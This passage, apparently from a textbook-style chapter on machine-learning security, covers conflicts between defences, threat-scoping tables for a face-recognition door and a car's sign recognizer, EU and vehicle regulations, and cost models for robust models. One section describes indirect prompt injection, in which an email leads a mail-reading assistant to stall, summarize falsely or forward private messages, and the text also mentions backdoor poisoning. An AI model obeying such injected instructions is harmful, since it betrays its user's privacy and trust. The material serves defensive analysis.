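A simpler conflict arises when one defence uses a weakness that a later defence repairs, and *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) predicts conflicts on this basis. For example, a company can watermark its model by training it to give wrong labels to a few secret images. To prove that a rival has copied the model, the company checks whether the rival's model gives the same wrong labels. This watermark is a backdoor, so a defence that removes backdoors removes it too. Some owners instead identify copies through adversarial examples that fool both models, and adversarial training makes those examples less effective. In both cases, a weakness in the model's integrity helps the owner detect a breach of its confidentiality.

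Most of these results come from separate experiments with different models and data. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, note that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind the interactions, and offer a software library for testing a defence against attacks it was not designed to stop. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the competing properties at the same time, so that a developer can reject a model if another does better on one property and equally well on the rest. The choice among the remaining models depends on what the owner most needs to protect.

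These conflicts count against the original objection. If integrity and confidentiality were one property, a defence could not strengthen one and weaken the other, as adversarial training did in the experiments.

### Indirect prompt injection

A single technique can violate any of the three properties. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives its user's instructions and the outside material through the same channel, and may follow the wrong ones. Vassilev and colleagues list the technique under availability, integrity and privacy alike. Suppose that an assistant can read its user's mail, search the web and send messages. A stranger could send an email that tells it to do any of the following:

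- carry out a long, pointless task before each answer, or stop using its search function, which is an attack on availability
- summarize a document falsely or leave out a source, which is an attack on integrity
- forward private messages to the stranger, which is an attack on confidentiality

The stranger needs the same access each time, and only the wording of the email changes.

Forwarded messages are the hardest case for the distinction between integrity and confidentiality attacks, because the forced action is itself the disclosure. In one version, the model first gets the user to reveal information and then leaks it, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as a blend of integrity and privacy attacks. The assistant's behaviour and the user's messages are still separate assets, and the user can protect one when the other fails. Since no current defence stops every injection, Vassilev and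 colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will succeed, for example by giving separate models different permissions. If an assistant can read private mail but can't send anything out, an injection can't make it forward that mail to a stranger, though it may still make the assistant give its user a false summary.

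## Scoping threats by the property at stake

Some defences weaken others, so the owner of a door or the maker of a car has to decide which threats matter most before choosing defences. Security analysts call this threat scoping. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks but don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the organization and what it uses the system for.

### From an asset to a test

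The procedure below starts from what the owner wants to protect and leaves the choice of defence until last.

1. Name the asset, such as the decision to unlock, and draw a boundary around the cameras, software and people that the analysis will cover.
2. Choose the property that must hold for that asset.
3. Describe the harmful error or disclosure as an event in the world. "A stranger gets into the building" is better than "the model errs".
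4. Ask who would gain from that event.
5. List the access that this person has, or could get.
6. Find the cheapest way to cause the same harm without machine learning.
7. Choose a test that measures the harmful event.
8. Choose a defence that addresses the attacker's access, and repeat the test with the defence in place.

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary in step 1. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes an attacker who makes a car's vision software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car might still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or if its designers have programmed it never to cross a blind junction at high speed. If it does, the attack has succeeded against the vision software but failed against the car as a whole. The wider boundary is the right one for deciding whether anyone is in danger, but the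 narrower one is still useful to the engineers who maintain the detector, because an attacker may also defeat the other safeguards.

*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) lists the consequences for a model separately from those for the system that uses it. In biometric access control, the model makes a wrong match, and the consequence for the system is that an intruder assumes an employee's identity and gets past a barrier. The system boundary also has to include anyone whose answers the system relies on, such as the remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus was not a school bus.

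Step 4 rules out some well-known attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), discuss a printed sticker that prevents face recognition when someone wears it on a hat. A person who wants to pass unnoticed would hardly choose a conspicuous sticker, because a guard who saw it might look more closely. They also discuss an attack that copied a commercial translation service for one pair of languages. The service covers more than 100 languages, so copying all of it would mean repeating the attack about 5,000 times, and a competitor might as well build his own. (This assumes that he wants the whole service. Someone who needs only one pair of languages might find the copy worthwhile.)

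### Scoping the door

The table applies the procedure to the office door. Some properties have more than one row because the door has several assets.

| Property and asset | Harm, and who gains | Access | Cheapest route without machine learning | Test | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the decision to unlock | a stranger gets in; a thief or spy | his own face and whatever he can hold or wear | follow an employee through the door | share of each kind of fake that opens the door | card as well as camera, detection of fakes, limit on attempts |
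| Integrity of the templates | an outsider enrols as an employee; a thief or spy | an account that can change the database | bribe whoever enrols new staff | try to add or replace a template without permission | access controls, signed records, a second person to approve enrolment |
| Availability of entry | staff can't get in; a dismissed employee or an extortionist | the outside of the door | paint over the lens | failed attempts needed to lock the door, and time to reopen it | attempt limits for each card, another way in |
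| Confidentiality of the templates | an outsider identifies the staff or rebuilds their faces; a data thief or stalker | a copy of the database | photograph staff as they leave | rebuild faces from templates and match them with other photographs | encryption, revocable templates, deletion when staff leave |
| Confidentiality of the supplier's training photographs | someone learns that a photograph was in the data; a journalist or litigant | queries to the network | ask a former employee of the supplier | membership inference at a low false positive rate | differential privacy, no scores in the output |

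Different people have to act on different rows. A guard can watch for strangers who follow employees in, but only the supplier can train the network with differential privacy. The owner can still require the door's software to report "match" or "no match" without a score. Raff and colleagues recommend this to limit what an attacker learns.

The easiest attack often exploits an ordinary security failure. Raff and colleagues describe a face-recognition company that misconfigured a web service and left its code and training data open to anyone. An attacker who found them could have looked up whose photographs were in the data, without needing membership inference. The exposed code and data would also have helped the attacker prepare a white-box attack on the model's decisions. Raff and colleagues suggest keeping the original data offline and working with a watermarked copy. The watermark helps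 the company recognize its data if somebody else uses it.

### Scoping the car

For the car, the confidential assets are mostly records of where it has been and what its cameras have filmed.

| Property and asset | Harm, and who gains | Access | Cheapest route without machine learning | Test | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the decision to stop | the car enters a junction without stopping; a saboteur or competitor | a public sign, and perhaps a car of the same model | cover or remove the sign | share of whole approaches, at normal speed, in which the car stops at the line | map, memory of signs, sensors that detect crossing traffic |
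| Integrity of the map and software | many cars ignore the same sign; a saboteur | the maker's update servers | bribe an employee who can change the map | try to install an altered update | signed updates, review of map changes |
| Availability of the car and the road | cars stop without reason; an extortionist or protester | a billboard, a projector or a printed image | park across the lane | unnecessary stops per approach to a false sign, and delay in recognizing real ones | checks on depth and location, a time limit for processing |
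| Confidentiality of location history | someone learns where the driver lives and when she is out; a burglar or stalker | her account, the maker's servers or the car's memory | hide a tracking device on the car | try to read the history from each place that stores it | encryption, short storage periods |
| Confidentiality of camera recordings | someone identifies passers-by or looks inside a garage; a stalker or curious employee | the maker's servers | follow the car with a camera | try to open recordings from an ordinary staff account | limits on staff access, blurring before upload |
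| Confidentiality of the sign recognizer | someone copies it; a competitor, or an attacker who is preparing stickers | a car of the same model | hire an engineer who worked on it | how closely a copy reproduces the model's answers | protected hardware, though a substitute may serve the attacker as well |

An easier attack doesn't always eliminate the threat of a harder one. For example, an attacker can cover a stop sign instead of using stickers that affect only one maker's cars, but only if he doesn't care whom he hurts. Similarly, a tracking device can replace stolen location history for a stalker who has chosen one victim, but not for a thief who wants the movements of every customer. Encryption on the maker's servers has to protect against the thief.

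The tables also don't rank the threats. Raff and colleagues follow the convention of multiplying the probability of an attack by the cost of its consequences. Suppose the door's owner expects one intruder to follow an employee in every two years and one to come wearing a mask every 50 years. Either intruder would cost him $20,000. The expected losses are $10,000 and $400 a year, so a mask detector priced at $2,000 a year would cost five times as much as it could save. If the room held designs worth $2 million to a competitor, the expected loss from masks would be $40,000 a year at the same frequency. The frequency would probably rise, because a larger prize attracts more attackers. These numbers are imaginary, and an owner's estimates might not be much better, but even rough ones show that the contents of the room matter more than the quality of the camera.

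### Defending the wrong property

Encrypting the stored templates addresses the table's row about stolen templates but not its row about the decision to unlock. Suppose the owner reads that masks have opened similar doors and responds with a familiar security measure, encrypting his templates. To compare a visitor with Alice, the software decrypts her template and calculates the same score as before, so a mask that scored 0.96 still scores 0.96. Some newer methods compare encrypted templates without decrypting them, but they are meant to give the same answers as before, so they should accept the mask too.

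Differential privacy is easier to mistake for a defense against evasion, because it changes the model itself and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee limits how much one training record can affect the model, but an evasion attack leaves the training data alone and changes the input. Suppose the developer of the linear stop-sign model trained it with $\varepsilon = 1$. An attacker who studies the weights can learn very little about whether a particular photograph contributed to them. But the weights are fixed after training, and changing each feature by 0.02 in the right direction still lowers the score by 2. The noise added during training may even have made the model easier to fool.

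The mathematics of differential privacy can also limit evasion if a developer applies it to the input instead of the training data. In 2019, Lecuyer and others treated the pixels of an image as the records and added noise inside the network during each classification. Changing a few pixels could then alter the expected output only by a limited amount. This method protects the prediction but not the people in the training data, so a developer who claims "differential privacy" has to specify which records the guarantee covers.

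The opposite mistake is to accept a robustness score as evidence of privacy. Suppose two suppliers each report that their face recognizer correctly names the person in 80% of photographs that an attacker has altered. On unaltered photographs, the first recognizer has a confidence of 0.95 in the right name whether or not it trained on the photograph. The second has a confidence of 0.99 for photographs it trained on and 0.80 for the rest. An attacker who guesses that a photograph was in the training set whenever the confidence is above 0.9 will always be right about the second recognizer, but will do no better than chance with the first. The robustness score doesn't show this difference because it counts only whether each name was right.

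A model with a higher robustness score may even have worse privacy, as Song and colleagues found when they tested adversarial training. A buyer who cares about both properties should ask for both measurements on the same version of the model. If the supplier tested robustness on one version and privacy on another, it may never have delivered a model with both results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

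European law treats forced errors and leaks as separate problems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording covers a sticker on a stop sign more easily than FIPS 199 does, because it doesn't require anyone to have modified stored information. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against:

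- poisoned training data or pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

A provider who documents only adversarial training has therefore dealt with one item on the list.

Article 15 uses "robustness" differently from most researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults that arise within the system or its surroundings, such as a car missing a sign in snow, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, in the next paragraph. A laboratory's "robustness score" against adversarial examples is therefore mainly evidence about cybersecurity in the Act's sense.

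The article sets no minimum scores. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte identifies shortcomings in these provisions and intends the analysis to inform the technical standards that are meant to make them specific.

Whether Article 15 applies to the office door depends on how the door checks faces. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Recital 54, also on the firm's site, mentions "secure access to premises" among the purposes of these excluded systems. A door that checks a face against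 the template for one card therefore falls outside the list.

The case of a door with only a camera is less clear, because nobody claims an identity. It depends on whether the identification is "remote", which under the Act means that it takes place without the person's active involvement. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that they are not binding. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the guidelines distinguish remote systems from those that require active and conscious involvement, such as standing in front of a door sensor. In an example from the Commission, a system films people as they walk through a corridor into a stadium and compares them with a database of people who have registered. The Commission regards the registered people as actively participating.

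On that reasoning, the camera-only door would probably stay off the high-risk list too, even though it is far more likely to admit a stranger by chance. Recital 54 justifies the high-risk label by the danger that inaccurate remote identification will discriminate by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and burglary is not the main concern of this part of the Act. A casino that compares every visitor with a list of cheats would find it harder to avoid that label, because visitors take no active part in the identification. Data protection law still applies to employees' templates under both exclusions.

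These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, because standards and national authorities were late. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the maker may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A casino could therefore install an unchanged 2027 camera system in 2029 without bringing it under Article 15.

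### Vehicle rules

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Section B of Annex I lists the EU's vehicle approval laws, and the amended Act applies only a few of its articles to products in that section. According to the recitals to the 2026 regulation, the sectoral laws are expected to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 in due course. For now, the main cybersecurity rules for a car's sign recognizer come from vehicle law.

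UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicles. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States doesn't use the UN approval system. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a cybersecurity management system. It must also assess the risks to each vehicle type and show that it has dealt with them. An annex lists threats to consider, including false messages sent to the vehicle, denial of service, and unauthorized access to the owner's location data.

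The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer might argue that a sticker on a road sign is outside the scope because it never touches such a component, much as the founder in Calo and colleagues' hypothetical case might argue that he transmitted no code. But the sticker works by exploiting the car's software, and the risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk" besides those in the annex. A manufacturer that knows about published attacks on sign recognition would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

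Vehicle manufacturers commonly organize this work using the standard ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), whose method for analysing threats resembles the procedure above. Engineers identify assets and the property that matters for each, describe the damage if that property is lost, and work out the paths an attacker could take. They rate the damage separately for safety, finances, operation of the vehicle and privacy. They can rate the feasibility of an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment it requires. They then decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

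For the stop sign, the method would rate the sticker attack as severe for safety and negligible for privacy. Leaked location data would get roughly the opposite ratings. Feasibility is harder to rate because it can change suddenly. Designing a sticker takes expertise and probably a car to test it on, but someone who downloads a finished design needs only a printer. The standard covers electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, so a sign that has fallen over is a matter for safety engineers. If they work separately from the cybersecurity team, each group may assume the other is responsible for making the car safe at a junction where it detects no sign.

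### The case against robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, meaning models that attackers can't easily force into errors. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. To compare the costs, let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model and $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a forced error costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. The two models cost the same when

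$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z).$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = pA$. With a 95% accurate model and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs, the robust model's accuracy must be within a hundredth of a percentage point of 95%.

The result changes greatly if forced errors cost more. Solving the equation for $z$, with $k = c_a/c_n$, gives

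$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

When a forced error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one and attacks are 1% of inputs, the robust model could lose almost 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this, noting, for example, that someone who receives a loan through an ordinary error may return the money or face a court order, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

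Training costs add to the case against robustness. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train. If the extra cost per prediction is $D_R$ and all errors cost the same, an error must cost at least $D_R/(pA-z)$ to justify the robust model. Suppose robust training costs an extra $100,000, spread over a million predictions, and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. With the same 1% of attacks, each error must cost at least $22. If accuracy falls by 0.95 percentage points or more, the robust model isn't justified however much an error costs.

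Real robust models do worse than the formula assumes because they still make more errors on attacks than on other inputs. With the accuracies that Song and colleagues measured, their adversarially trained face recognizer would break even if attacks made up about 2.0% of photographs, rather than the 1.6% given by the formula. If a forced error did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, one attack in about 4,800 photographs would be enough.

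An owner rarely knows $p$. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which gives a probable upper limit on $p$. If the checkers examine 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, the owner can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs, provided the checkers would recognize one. Such an audit is weak evidence against a rare attack on a single valuable target, which could easily be missing from the sample.

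Raff and colleagues also grade attacks by how much the attacker knows.

| Attack | Little knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | unrealistic | unrealistic | impractical |
| Inversion and extraction | solvable | solvable | impractical |
| Evasion | realistic | realistic | impractical |

"Solvable" means that existing techniques, chiefly differential privacy, can greatly reduce the risk without a robust model. "Impractical" means that getting the necessary information would take the attacker too many resources. For example, someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a cancer diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. The grades are for an average company and rest partly on the judgment of Raff and colleagues, though they cite one test in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with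 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

A recommended defense against poisoning is to digitally sign every training example together with its label. Changing either one later invalidates the signature. An attacker can still alter an image before it is labeled, or get a job as a labeler, and the company will then sign the bad example as if it were genuine. But the attacker can affect only new data this way, so the company can go back to an earlier version of the dataset.

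### What attackers do in practice

Raff and colleagues build on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023), which compares research on these attacks with the incentives of people who carry them out. Its study of a commercial phishing detector found simple image edits and no sign of optimization. About 2% of the pages that the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial. The detector would have marked any page that fooled it completely as safe, which would have left that page out of the sample, so the 2% figure doesn't estimate $p$ for the whole detector.

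Winder and colleagues describe how Tumblr users got adult pictures past the site's filter by adding innocent, unrelated content. Researchers also got malware past the antivirus program Cylance by adding strings of text that it associated with harmless files. An owner who tests a system only against gradient-based attacks could miss tricks like these, which take less skill.

Raff and colleagues favour a robust model most clearly in the Cylance case. Anybody could buy the program and take it apart at home, so limiting queries or asking customers to register would not have stopped the attack. In their case studies, robust models seem most useful when attackers can reverse-engineer a product or have already gained full knowledge of the model through a data theft. Raff and colleagues also recommend that governments, banks, and companies that supply models for other companies' products assess the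 risk and make their most exposed models robust.

By these criteria, a car's sign recognizer is a good candidate, since every buyer gets a copy of it. The office door is a weaker candidate because a card and a limit on attempts already restrict what a stranger can do, although an attacker could buy the same camera and practise at home.

Other specialists consider the threat more serious. Lohn describes weaknesses in machine learning as pervasive and cheap to exploit. He used published methods and free computing to make an image recognizer label a university building as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Vassilev and colleagues state that people have demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions and that attacks are steadily growing in sophistication and impact. Lohn still agrees with much of the remedy, because he expects protection to come mainly from redundant components and human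 oversight, not from the model.

Some of the grades also look too optimistic. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor with a tiny share of poisoned images, and developers often train on public data that they did not collect or sign. The grade "solvable" depends on how strong a differential privacy guarantee a company can use in practice. Raff and colleagues cite the US Census Bureau as a successful user, but the $\varepsilon$ of the bureau's 2020 release was too large to guarantee much privacy in the worst case. The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence, since a company may never find out about a forced error that succeeded.

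Raff and colleagues don't expect their advice to hold indefinitely. Attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies close other routes, so they suggest including robustness in long-term plans. An owner who installs a turnstile to stop strangers from following employees in makes the next intruder more likely to try a mask, and should go through the table again.
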